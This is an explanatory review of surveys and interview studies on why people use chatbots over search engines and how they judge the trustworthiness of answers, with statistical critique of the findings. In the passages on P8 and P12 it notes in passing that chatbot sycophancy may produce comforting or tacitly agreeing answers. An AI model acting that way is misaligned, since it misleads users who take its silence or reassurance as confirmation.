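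People rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as the neutral point. These are the averages:

| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier, despite errors | 3.54 | 2.38 |
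| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite errors | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, despite errors | 3.48 | 2.68 |

The daily ChatGPT users trusted it more, found it more human-like and were more willing to put up with errors. They trusted Google no less than the other group did, so a loss of trust in search doesn't explain their use of ChatGPT. When asked to choose, 58% of them said they trusted ChatGPT more than Google, while 83% of the other group chose Google.

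Yazan and colleagues conclude that users may be willing to trade factual accuracy for a more personal experience. I think the questions are too loose to support a much stronger claim. The full statement was that the person would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, "even if it sometimes provides incorrect or misleading information". People might agree with this because they think Google's results are sometimes misleading too, in which case they aren't giving up any accuracy. The statement also leaves out how often ChatGPT is wrong and about what. Someone might accept an error rate of one in fifty for film dates but not for drug doses. Agreement was also weak, with an average of 3.5, halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree".

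The researchers also offer the more reassuring explanation that people who use both tools every day may be relaxed about ChatGPT's mistakes because they ask ChatGPT first and then check important facts on Google. The survey didn't ask whether they do this.

The paper also claims that middle-aged adults use ChatGPT less than younger ones but trust it more, which might put them at greater risk. Its figures only partly support this. Average trust was 4.26 among people aged 30 to 40, but 3.79 among those aged 40 to 55, the lowest of any age group. Each group had only 32 to 51 people, so I wouldn't rely much on either average.

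### Why the trust figures differ so much

Depending on the survey, 20% of people trust chatbots, or half of people trust AI answers, or the average user gives ChatGPT more than 4 out of 5. These results look contradictory, but the surveys put different questions to different people:

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Online adults in 48 markets | News from chatbots | 20% trust it |
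| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Those who use chatbots for news | News from chatbots | 44% trust it |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Online adults in six countries | ChatGPT | 29% trust it |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Those who had just seen AI summaries | AI summaries | 50% trust them |
| Yun and Bickmore | Prolific workers who used chatbots for health | The health information they got | Median 4 out of 5 |
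| Yazan and colleagues | Prolific workers who use ChatGPT daily | ChatGPT | Average 4.3 out of 5 |

The rows in the table probably differ most in whether they include non-users. The two rows from 2026 show this most clearly because they come from the same question in the same survey. Every high figure in the table comes from people who had used the tool or at least seen its answers.

Trust also depends on the subject. News is a hard case for a chatbot, because the facts change by the hour and many people distrust the journalists whose work it summarises. In the 2026 report, trust in news from search engines was also low, at 32% according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Only 37% of people trust most news, so the 20% figure for chatbots is weaker evidence of distrust in chatbots themselves than it seems. None of these surveys asked the public how much they trust ChatGPT on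 something simple, such as how long to boil an egg, and I'd expect that figure to be much higher.

Judging a tool is also different from judging its answers. People asked to rate ChatGPT may think about the company, their privacy or a news story about a lawyer who cited invented cases, while people asked to rate the information they got from it last month think of particular answers, most of which probably seemed fine. Someone can therefore reasonably distrust ChatGPT as a product and still believe what it told them about headaches.

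Recruiting from Prolific also complicates the results, because its workers spend a lot of time online and tend to be comfortable with technology. In May 2024, 77% of the people in Yun and Bickmore's survey had used ChatGPT in the past year. Three months later, only 33% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had ever used any chatbot. The Prolific sample was international, but that can't account for a gap this large.

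The surveys' different scales make their results look further apart than they are. An average of 4.3 out of 5 can't be converted into a percentage without knowing how the answers were distributed. It is also easy to agree that ChatGPT is "trustworthy" when the next option is "neither agree nor disagree". Large public surveys include many people who don't know or don't care, which lowers the percentage who say they trust it.

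### Does using a chatbot make people trust it?

Users trust chatbots more than non-users do in every survey that compares them. Countries with higher trust also tend to have higher use. In a chart from the 2026 news report, reproduced by The Decoder, each market's level of trust accounts for 81% of the variation in use (a linear R² of 0.81). Trust and use are both high in Nigeria, Kenya and India, and both low in the United Kingdom and Germany. The relationship is much weaker for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people come across news on social media by accident but have to decide to ask a chatbot for it, which they are more likely to do if they already trust chatbots.

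This is plausible, but the opposite is plausible too: people try a chatbot out of curiosity, find that the answers are mostly good, and come to trust it. Applying the 2026 percentages to 1,000 people shows why the survey can't decide between the two:

| | Trust news from chatbots | Don't say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Don't use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |

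If trust comes first and never changes, then 197 of the 1,000 people trust chatbots from the start, and 44 of them (22%) begin using one for news, compared with 56 of the other 803 (7%). This would produce the table exactly.

The table would be exactly the same if trust had no effect on who starts using chatbots. In this case, 170 people trust chatbots at first, and 100 people take them up at random, including 17 of the 170. After some good experiences, another 27 of the 100 come to trust them, so 44 of the users now do. A third possibility is that many people try a chatbot, and those who catch it making mistakes stop using it. The remaining users would then trust it more than average, even if using it had never raised anybody's trust.

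A liking for new technology could also lead people both to use chatbots and to trust them. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, a favourable attitude to AI had a correlation of 0.36 with using chatbots for health information, one of the strongest relationships they found.

Some of the evidence fits one explanation better than the others, but none of it is decisive. Among American non-users, 45% gave inaccuracy as a major reason, which suggests that distrust keeps some people away. But 56 users in the table don't say they trust chatbots, so some people will use one without trusting it much, perhaps because it is quick or because they intend to check its answers. More people trust chatbots without using them for news (153) than do both (44), so trust alone is not enough to make someone a user.

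Differences between age groups suggest that heavier use doesn't always go with greater trust. In the survey by Yazan and colleagues, people over 55 used ChatGPT the least but rated its trustworthiness 4.15 on average, while those aged 18 to 30 used it the most and rated it 3.81. Young Americans are also the heaviest users of chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. That question concerns AI's future rather than the accuracy of its answers, but the result shows that heavy use of chatbots doesn't necessarily make people think well of AI.

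To find out whether trust leads to use or use builds trust, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they start using a chatbot. If trust leads to use, people who later start should already trust chatbots more than those who don't. If use builds trust, new users' trust should rise after they start, and by more than that of people who never do. Following people who give up would show how much of the gap in trust between users and non-users comes from disappointed users leaving. Randomly encouraging some non-users to try a chatbot would be better still because it would also rule out attitudes to technology as an explanation.

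## Interviews on why people choose a chatbot over search

A survey can show how many people look things up with ChatGPT, but ready-made answers are a poor way to find out why someone chose it over Google for a particular question. In *Push me, pull you*, Shah, Makri and colleagues (2026) asked twenty people why they had used chatbots instead of search for questions on subjects as varied as breastfeeding, glaucoma and interest rates.

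Seven of the twenty participants gave critical-incident interviews, in which each picked one occasion that had shaped how they use chatbots and went through it in detail. All seven showed the interviewer the conversation. The researchers watched the other thirteen over Zoom while they explored one or more controversial topics with a chatbot, and interviewed them afterwards. Participants were 22 to 60 years old. The researchers recruited twelve from their own networks, four from Medium and other online forums, and four through other participants.

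The seven interviews are better evidence of why people choose a chatbot, because they are about a real decision to use one. The other thirteen people used a chatbot because the session required it. They could explain what they liked about it and what annoyed them about search engines, but nobody observed them choosing between the two. The paper doesn't give the session dates or chatbot versions, so it is unclear how many participants had a chatbot that could search the web.

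### A model from migration research

Shah and colleagues sort the reasons into push and pull factors, terms from the study of migration. A push factor is something bad about the place a person leaves, such as a recession, and a pull factor is something good about the destination, such as a mild climate. *The push-pull-mooring model of consumer service switching* (Marx, 2025) reviews 148 studies that apply the idea to customers who switch services. In those studies, the most common push factor is dissatisfaction with the old service, and the most common pull factor is the attractiveness of the new one.

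The full model's third part, mooring, covers personal and social circumstances that keep people where they are or make it easier to leave, such as a migrant's family ties or a customer's switching costs. In the studies that Marx could combine, dissatisfaction, attractiveness and switching costs together explained 30% of the variation in people's intention to switch.

Shah and colleagues adopted the model during their analysis because it fitted what participants had told them. They don't develop the mooring part, so they have little to report about people who stay with Google, for instance out of habit. Marx points out that migration researchers have also paid less attention to what is good about the old place and bad about the new one.

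A lesson from migration research is that people move because of what they believe about where they live and where they could go, and they may be wrong about both. Similarly, someone can be drawn to ChatGPT because they believe it is neutral, whether or not it is.

### What pushes people away

Search engines work poorly for complicated personal situations. One participant, P20, wanted to breastfeed a child without having been pregnant, and had to take their age and several illnesses into account. P20 couldn't find a Google query that worked, and found that people rarely write clearly about such things online. ChatGPT quickly produced a summary with options that P20 hadn't considered. Another, P4, was in the United States on a student visa and wanted to use cryptocurrency to move money from an Indian bank to an American one. P4 believed that no keywords would bring up an article about that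 exact case.

P4 may well have been right, because there may be no such article. A chatbot will still write an answer by combining what its training text or search results contain about similar cases. This is very useful when the combined information fits the user's situation. But a language model is more likely to be wrong about an unusual combination of circumstances, and the user has the fewest sources to check the answer against.

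Some participants were disappointed with people rather than with Google. P2 had asked a doctor about the outlook for glaucoma and expected a fuller explanation, like those chatbots give. P2 also worried that the doctor would think the questions stupid, whereas ChatGPT would answer the same question repeatedly without getting angry. Shah and colleagues describe a carry-over effect, in which habits formed with chatbots raise people's expectations of human conversation. That fits P2's account, but patients complained about hurried doctors long before ChatGPT, so P2 might have been disappointed anyway.

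Others distrusted institutions. P20 and their partner needed to know whether Italy and Poland would recognise them both as parents. They found the Italian government's website incomplete and blamed Italian politicians for misinformation. ChatGPT gave them an answer that drew on forums and user comments as well as official pages. P18 suspected that a "deep state" controls the government and the internet, and saw chatbots as neutral, which is strange because chatbots learn largely from the internet. P20's complaint was more specific and reasonable, though forum posts can't establish how an Italian official will apply the law.

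Some participants also distrusted ordinary websites. When P2 looked up the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, they suspected that partisans had written much of the material, and checking it all seemed like too much work. P4 found conflicting and "shady" advice about cryptocurrency, so they turned to ChatGPT for something legally sounder. They knew that ChatGPT is not a legal adviser but still gave up their plan based on its answer.

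The last push factor is scaremongering in search results. P9 was considering a retreat where people take psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and Google returned conspiracy theories, many warnings and a story about someone walking off a cliff. P9 liked the chatbot's calmer answers, but admitted that they could have asked it for the extreme cases and had chosen not to. Some of the warnings on Google may have been worth reading, and readers can't tell which ones from a calm summary.

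### What draws people to a chatbot

Most of what drew participants to chatbots mirrored what pushed them away from search. They liked getting one summary instead of many contradictory pages, and being able to reply to it. P22 knowingly accepted the risk of error to save effort, saying that getting the information in one go made it easier to accept "even if it's not necessarily true".

P8 used the chatbot's conversational format more fully than the other participants. P8 wondered whether they were a narcissist, so they told the chatbot to act as a psychologist, ask ten questions and give a verdict. It answered no, partly on the grounds that narcissists don't doubt themselves in this way, and P8 accepted the answer. P8 believed that chatbots "know everything about everything" and are more objective than a friend or a psychiatrist, who might try to make them feel better. Shah and colleagues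 call this a halo effect, in which a general impression of expertise makes people less critical of particular answers. P8 also overlooked sycophancy, which may make a chatbot at least as likely as a friend to give a comforting answer.

Participants also valued chatbots for finding obscure information. P9 believed that search engines bury medical trials of psychedelic drugs, and asked ChatGPT whether psilocybin can cure anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. ChatGPT answered with a clear yes, which persuaded P9 that chatbots are good at finding obscure information. But this answer is not evidence that ChatGPT found the trials, or that the trials support what it said.

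How confident an answer sounded affected how much people checked it. P2 said they calmed down and checked less if the AI was confident that a symptom was nothing serious, but looked at Harvard Medical School's pages, research papers or Reddit if it was vague. Chatbots can sound just as confident when they are wrong, so a confident tone is not a good reason to check less.

P21, who asked how sporting bodies distinguish men from women, trusted the answer for nearly the opposite reason. P21 read that something "can" discourage some athletes, where an opinionated writer might have put "will", and took the milder word as a sign of objectivity. Both confident and cautious wording can therefore raise trust, though neither shows whether the answer is right.

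### Hearing agreement in a neutral answer

Shah and colleagues found that participants often took a neutral answer as agreement with their view. One participant, P1, suspected that banks were wrong to fight inflation simply by raising interest rates. P1 said ChatGPT confirmed this "without actually saying, whether it is right or wrong", and came away horrified, thinking the situation was worse than they had realised.

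One interviewee, P12, believed that the American government profits from obesity and asked the chatbot how it does so. The answer suggested possible ways, such as tax revenue from fast-food chains, along with hedges and alternative points to consider. P12 explained that they expected the chatbot to tell them directly if it was certain they were wrong. It hadn't, so P12 concluded that they were right.

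This inference is reliable only to the extent that the chatbot contradicts people who are wrong. Suppose someone is 50% confident that they are right, and the chatbot never contradicts people who are right. If it contradicts 90% of those who are wrong, hearing no objection should raise the person's confidence to about 91%. If it contradicts only 10% of them, their confidence should rise to about 53%. Sycophancy moves chatbots towards the second case, but P12 reasoned as if in the first. P12's question also assumed that the government profited, so an answer that simply addressed the question would not have challenged that assumption.

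Two people with opposite views on a controversial question could therefore read the same balanced answer and both become more certain of their views. The study makes this plausible but doesn't test it. It relies on a few people's descriptions of their own reactions and didn't measure anyone's opinions before and after on a common scale.

It also describes an opposite case, P22, who regarded gender identity as a fad and asked ChatGPT how many genders there are. The chatbot answered and also described long-established communities such as the hijras of South Asia, whom P22 hadn't known about. P22 began to question their view and planned to look for books and videos from the other side. They appreciated that ChatGPT had offered points to think about without rejecting their opinion outright. The new facts seem to have prompted P22's doubts, but P1 and P12 also received new facts, so these alone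 don't explain why P22 responded differently.

The Israeli-Palestinian conflict was an exception. Every participant who explored it thought the chatbot was biased, whichever side they favoured. Shah and colleagues attribute this to how strongly people feel about the subject. P1, who had only a "gut feeling" about one question, felt supported by an answer that took no side, but someone with a firm position may take such an answer as opposition. Alternatively, some of the answers may really have been slanted, since they varied from person to person.

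This exception also weakens the idea that people need to think a chatbot is neutral before they will use it. P2, one of those who asked about the conflict, still valued the chatbot for saving time and distress, and the reduced effort was apparently enough reason to use it.

Neutrally worded answers can also change people's opinions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced people's social and political opinions, though nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. The researchers attribute this to biases the models acquired in training. Such biases would move readers toward the summary's slant, whereas hearing agreement in a neutral answer would move readers further toward the views they already hold.

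### Fifty-three people in India and the United States

*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held in October 2025 with 27 adults in the United States and 26 in India. The research was for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), which studies how people get information and advises news organisations. In each hour-long video call, the interviewee described how they keep up with the news, shared their screen and talked through a chatbot query as they made it, then went back over old conversations.

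The researchers recruited through Respondent, a platform for finding research participants, and accepted only people who used a chatbot at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. They sought variety in age, income, education and politics. Even so, CNTI's *Chatbots for News report topline* (2026) lists 20 of the 27 Americans as daily users, compared with about a quarter of American adults in the Pew Research Center's survey. Twenty-five of the 26 Indians had a university degree. ChatGPT was the most common chatbot in both countries, and 44 of the 53 interviewees used it regularly.

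CNTI sorted people's reasons for seeking information into four needs, using a scheme that news organisations developed for their audiences. The table lists the needs in order of importance to the interviewees.

| Need | How interviewees used chatbots for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To act | As the usual starting point for a decision or task | Comparing the candidates for mayor before filling in a ballot |
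| To know | For narrow updates and for checking claims | Asking for the latest polls in an election |
| To understand | For background, causes and other points of view | Having an outage at Amazon's cloud service explained in plain terms |
| To feel | Rarely | Looking for the worst parts of a tax and spending law |

Every interviewee talked at length about needing information to help them do something, and almost all usually started with a chatbot when they needed such information. They asked what new tariffs or visa rules would mean for their work, how much protein they were eating and how to renovate a home. This is hard to see in usage records because OpenAI's "asking" category combines questions that lead to a decision with ones people ask out of curiosity.

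The chatbots may have encouraged some of this, since people who get next steps without asking may come to expect them. One American asked about the status of a government shutdown and was pleased to also get advice on stocking up and finding food pantries. In another conversation, an interviewee asked about changes to work visas, and the chatbot offered to explain what each change meant for someone in their position. The low rank of "feel" is also weak evidence, since CNTI acknowledges that its conversations didn't focus on that need.

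Some interviewees in India also asked chatbots for predictions. Two used forecasts of Bitcoin prices to make immediate trading decisions. Another, who had already lost money by following a chatbot's advice, still asked for share forecasts but now treated the answers with great scepticism.

All 53 interviewees used other sources as well as chatbots to find out what was happening in the world, such as news sites, YouTube and social media, and many moved back and forth between these and the chatbot while looking into a single question. People who "move" to ChatGPT mostly keep using Google too, so the comparison with migration is misleading here. One American called chatbots "an 80/20 source", meaning they give 80% of the information for 20% of the effort.

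An Indian interviewee in CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* got a five-day itinerary for Dubai in under 20 seconds and thought that compiling it from travel blogs and booking sites would have taken four or five hours. A student with an exam in ten minutes asked for a physics topic in simple terms. Most interviewees liked the short bullet points, clear headings and lack of advertisements, and CNTI thought the layout mattered to them about as much as the content. Several liked being able to ask questions that might sound stupid. One American had used Microsoft's Copilot to get around a confusing website and wouldn't have admitted to a person that they were stuck.

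In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, most interviewees treated links as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them. One American saw no need to double-check answers because it was always possible to do so. Interviewees mainly checked an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would be serious, as with legal rights. They most often checked by asking a second chatbot the same question, which is a weak test if both were trained on the same pages.

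Well over half of the interviewees recalled getting wrong information from a chatbot at least once, but they kept using them. CNTI accepted only weekly users, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad answer, so the interviews can't show that mistakes rarely drive people away.

### Which reasons recur

The two studies overlap a good deal, though their interviewees, topics and methods differed.

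| Reason for using a chatbot | Shah and colleagues | CNTI |
|---|---|---|
| Less time and effort | One summary in place of conflicting pages | A travel plan in seconds |
| An answer that fits the person | The breastfeeding question | Explanations at the right level of detail |
| No fear of being judged | Repeated questions about glaucoma | Help with a confusing website |
| Apparent neutrality | Common, except on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict | Interviewees divided |
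| Relief from alarming content | Psilocybin and dating apps | Complaints about sensational news, but not a main reason |
| Suggestions about what to do next | Not a separate factor | Especially popular in the United States |
| Clean layout | Not a separate factor | Liked by most interviewees |

The first three reasons are the best supported. They appeared both in CNTI's interviews and in a study that recruited mostly through the researchers' own networks, and they applied to ordinary and sensitive questions alike. Students gave similar reasons in *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape* (2025). They found it easier to learn from one continuous conversation than from a series of links, and one preferred asking ChatGPT after class to raising a hand. Their choice of tool also depended on the topic, how much depth they wanted and whether they meant to learn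 something or just finish their homework.

It is harder to tell how much apparent neutrality matters to people choosing a chatbot. Thirteen of the twenty people in the study by Shah and colleagues were there to explore controversial topics, on which almost anyone would worry about bias. CNTI selected people who follow the news and asked them about it, which probably also brought bias to mind. Some of CNTI's interviewees thought chatbots were less biased than other sources, while others worried that chatbots were biased too. Someone looking up a simple fact, such as how long to boil an egg, is unlikely to care about bias.

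Even the people who wanted neutrality disagreed about what it looks like. P9 tried to get a chatbot to recommend for or against taking psilocybin, and took its refusal as a sign of balance. One of CNTI's Indian interviewees pressed three chatbots for a yes or no on whether the US Federal Reserve chair would keep the job. ChatGPT and Perplexity answered yes, while Google's AI Mode replied that a yes or no was impossible. According to CNTI, the interviewee took this refusal as evidence that Google was involved in politics.

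The themes of scaremongering and searching for obscure information probably depend most on the choice of topics. The main examples are a psychedelic drug and the dangers of dating apps, and few everyday questions produce such frightening search results. Asking seven people for an occasion that had shaped their use of chatbots would also favour dramatic stories over routine ones. CNTI's findings may emphasise action partly because it started from a scheme that already listed "act" as one of four needs.

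Recruiting through personal networks has a different effect, because friends and colleagues of interaction design researchers are likely to be well educated and to resemble one another. The four people recruited by other participants may be similar too. This could make an unusual reason look common, or hide a reason that matters mainly to people with less schooling, such as difficulty reading official websites. It is less likely to explain the desire for speed or for a personal answer, which CNTI also found. But CNTI's sample can't fill every gap, because nearly all its Indian interviewees were graduates.

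Neither study can be used to rank the reasons by how common they are. CNTI's *About This Study* says that a theme generally appears in the report if at least three interviewees in one country shared it, which could be as few as one in nine. Both studies also recruited people who already used chatbots, which leaves out those who tried ChatGPT, found it unhelpful and went back to Google. They could have described what is good about search and bad about chatbots, the two subjects these interviews cover least.

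## Interviews on what makes people trust or doubt an answer

People can choose ChatGPT for its speed and still doubt its answers. *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?* (Jung, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with two familiar sources to find out what people base that judgement on. The study involved five focus groups and one interview, with fourteen people in all, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen, co-researchers examine trust levels of ChatGPT-generated content*. The study came out in May 2024, five months before ChatGPT search, when most ChatGPT answers had no links.

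In Penn State's *Q&A*, two of the researchers say that participants mostly went to Google first and Wikipedia second. Participants also looked things up with ChatGPT, but were sceptical of its results because it gave no references. They trusted Google for the variety of its results and for labelling advertisements, which they took as a sign of openness. They trusted Wikipedia because anyone who spots a mistake can correct it. They liked conversing with ChatGPT, and this made them trust it more.

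Most of the reasons participants gave for trusting Google and Wikipedia concern ways to notice or correct an error. Conversation is a weaker reason for trust, because a chat can be just as pleasant when the claim is false. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, calls the study "very small, preliminary". Most participants were in higher education and had spent two years hearing about the faults of generative AI, so we can infer little about other people from their preference for Google.

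### When the links arrived

A missing reference was a good reason to doubt ChatGPT in early 2024, but chatbots now often give links. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched twenty students in London use Microsoft's Copilot. It was built into the Edge browser, ran on GPT-4, searched the web with Bing and cited the pages it found. The students thought aloud while they looked up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip, and then answered questions. The paper doesn't date the sessions, but they probably took place well before publication, because several students listed Bard among the chatbots they had used, and Google renamed it Gemini in February 2024.

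The students liked the citations and worried less about hallucination because of them. One wanted "actual data I can trace", but few students traced it. Another said they "would not go the extra step" of opening the website if the answer gave them what they needed.

One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and praised a citation because it came from an NHS trust. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe a training course on talking to people in distress, which uses "Sage and Thyme" as a mnemonic. The student was confused but still called the answer correct, because excessive bleeding seemed a logical drawback of thyme, and then began to wonder whether it was true. In ordinary use, without an interviewer's questions, the student would probably have gone on believing that an NHS page supported the answer.

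Interviews about later tools had similar results. CNTI's interviewees also seldom opened links. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29, held in March 2025. Four of its six authors worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot. A 17-year-old said that with a link "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The same person had followed chatbots' links to fake websites and to sites that didn't exist. Another interviewee checked links by clicking on them but admitted to skipping this when in a hurry.

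Developers have largely dealt with the sceptics' complaint of 2024, but users don't necessarily judge answers better as a result. A link helps users who open it, but it makes right and wrong answers equally convincing to those who don't.

### After a false answer

Zhan, Xu and colleagues studied people who already knew that ChatGPT could be wrong in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024). They used Prolific to survey 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had received false or misleading answers. They then interviewed twelve of them in January and February 2024. Nearly all the interviewees used standard versions of ChatGPT, but the researchers don't specify whether these were free or paid, and only subscribers could use ChatGPT to browse the web at the time.

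The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for false beliefs that arise from ordinary use of a technology, without the machine intending to deceive. Most interviewees agreed that ChatGPT has no such intention. A robotics engineer said of its errors, "I take it as incompetence."

The survey used "deceptive" broadly. The most common fault was oversimplification, which 54% had encountered, followed by outdated information at 42%. An oversimplified answer may contain nothing false, and someone with a simple question, such as how long to boil an egg, might prefer it.

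After a bad answer, 54% of respondents carried on using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. The 7% figure is probably too low, because anyone who had stopped more than six months earlier couldn't take part. People who checked every answer were more likely to use it less than those who checked sometimes. They may have caught more errors, or checking may have used up the time they had saved.

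Eight interviewees had cut down on using ChatGPT for the task where it had made an error, and three had ignored the error and carried on. Those three said they used it for very simple tasks, where mistakes were easy to see. This suggests that many people respond to an error by changing what they ask rather than by giving up ChatGPT.

The interviewees found partly correct answers the hardest to deal with. A marketing manager asked for a list of leading thinkers in the industry and got a mix of real and invented names. Each name the manager recognised would have made the others more believable. If users check only a few names that look familiar and find them correct, they have weak evidence about the rest of the list. Checking names picked at random gives them better evidence.

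Nine interviewees decided whether to check an answer by how much it mattered. A civil servant, for example, would check anything like a medical diagnosis. Only one person, a solicitor, checked almost every answer in detail, but even the solicitor felt "incompetent" when an answer was on an unfamiliar subject and would then take it "as the truth". People's knowledge limits what they can check even when the stakes are high, so someone with a rare illness may struggle to check the answers that matter most to them.

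Interviews in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) suggest that people check answers more carefully when the stakes are higher. One participant used AI drafts for minor work but compared specialised answers with academic sources. Another had few worries about facts in an AI-written story but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Some participants relied less on answers they could not assess independently.

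Few users now seem to think that chatbots are always right. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, though a third of the people who had noticed one said it happened rarely. Only 39 respondents said they never verify answers, and 14 said they always do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults from the same month, in which 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Most people therefore learn little from being told that chatbots can be wrong, and need to know which answers are wrong.

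### Coding, summaries and references

People also trust ChatGPT more for some tasks than for others. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, and interviewed four. They do not give the survey date or the ChatGPT version in their description of the methods, so it is unclear whether the students were judging a tool with web search.

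The students rated their trust for eleven tasks from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These are some of the averages:

| Task | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 |
| Explaining | 3.02 |
| Coding | 3.01 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 |
| Finding references | 2.19 |

Even the most trusted task scored only in the middle of the scale. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, trusted ChatGPT to debug code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Looking up a fact rarely provides such a test, since a wrong date in an essay causes no visible failure.

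Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that students trust summaries because they are easy to verify, but they are easy to verify only for someone who has read the original. A student who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long article has no easy way to notice if it leaves out the main objection.

Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average of 3.43 for overall trust, compared with 2.85 for less frequent users. Those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than those who didn't or weren't sure (3.06 against 3.35). This second difference is barely statistically significant, and computer science students, who ought to understand the technology best, trusted ChatGPT about as much as everyone else. Students' claims to understand it are also unreliable, because Zhan and colleagues found that many interviewees couldn't accurately explain how ChatGPT works,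 whatever they had said about their knowledge in the survey.

Knowledge may also affect what people do after an error more than how much they trust the tool. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, people who claimed extensive knowledge were more likely to keep using ChatGPT after a false answer. A study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro may explain why. According to the summary in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experienced users treated a nonsensical reply as a malfunction and carried on, while novices saw the model as acting on its own and found this uncanny.

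Surprisingly, the Edinburgh students trusted ChatGPT least for references, but their trust in its references had the strongest correlation of any task with their overall trust (0.31). Bouyzourn and Birch attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. But with 115 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.47, a range that includes the correlations for problem-solving (0.24) and gathering information (0.23). The result may simply mean that people who trust ChatGPT a lot trust it even for references.

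Among the Edinburgh students, ratings of how human ChatGPT seems had no clear relationship with trust. One interviewee, a language student called Ella in the paper, said human-like touches made her feel "like I'm being tricked". By contrast, Jung and colleagues' participants found that conversation increased their trust. Both groups were small and mostly academic, so neither result is conclusive.

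### Good and bad reasons

Across these studies, people judge an answer by a few signs. A sign that an answer is right is useful to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and the reverse is true for a sign of error.

| Sign | In a user's words | Source | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For trust* | | | |
| The text is fluent | "It sounds great if you skim it" | Bouyzourn and Birch | Hardly at all, since false answers are fluent too |
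| Earlier answers were right | "accurate or close enough" | Bouyzourn and Birch | Useful for similar questions, if the user really checked |
| The answer is plausible | "how logical it is" | Seymour and colleagues | Catches absurd errors but not ordinary ones |
| ChatGPT has access to so much | "it knows all this other stuff, so it must be right" | Zhan and colleagues | Better for common facts than for rare ones |
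| *For doubt* | | | |
| References don't exist | "they were not existing" | Bouyzourn and Birch | Very useful, but only to those who look |
| The origin is unknown | "I don't know if it's from credible sources" | Bouyzourn and Birch | A reason to look for the source |
| The stakes are high | "I still wouldn't trust it fully for important tasks" | Bouyzourn and Birch | A reason to check, but no evidence of an error |
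| The text is shallow | "doesn't really say anything" | Bouyzourn and Birch | Limited, since a shallow answer may be accurate |

The civil servant quoted fourth was describing how people without a technical background might think. The first and last quotations both come from the same sentence by Ella. She liked ChatGPT's fluency at first, but came to distrust it after noticing that it repeated the same sentence structures.

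Tom gave another reason for trust, saying he could trust ChatGPT better "if it gives more consistent answers". A model that keeps changing its answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did about a birthday, is plainly guessing. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time.

### What people think they are talking to

Some of these judgements make more sense given how people think a chatbot works. Researchers call such ideas folk theories. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* points out that they can be useful even when they are wrong in detail. For instance, a user who thinks the chatbot has "forgotten" something will supply the missing context again. But each theory can also lead to its own mistakes.

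Most of the students in the Copilot study thought of it as a search engine that summarises what it finds. "It's made its own search", one explained. Seymour and colleagues note that this is surprisingly close to how Copilot works. But it is a mistake to assume that the summary must match the pages, because the language model may misread a page or cite the wrong one, as it did with thyme. The students' description is less accurate when a chatbot answers without searching, because the answer may not be based on any page.

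The comparison with search also led students to look for the wrong faults. They suspected that advertisers might pay to appear among the citations, as they do on Google, and that Copilot favoured Microsoft's own sites. Sensible as these suspicions are, they don't help a user notice when an impartial, reputable page has nothing to do with the answer.

When the interviewers asked how Copilot chose its information, students generally said by popularity, but they meant different things. Some thought it took the top search results or the most visited pages. One assumed that Copilot included a claim about honey because it appeared in everything written on the subject. Another believed that Copilot had learned from earlier users marking answers as good or bad. Someone who holds either of the last two beliefs may see less need to check an answer, thinking that many people have already confirmed it.

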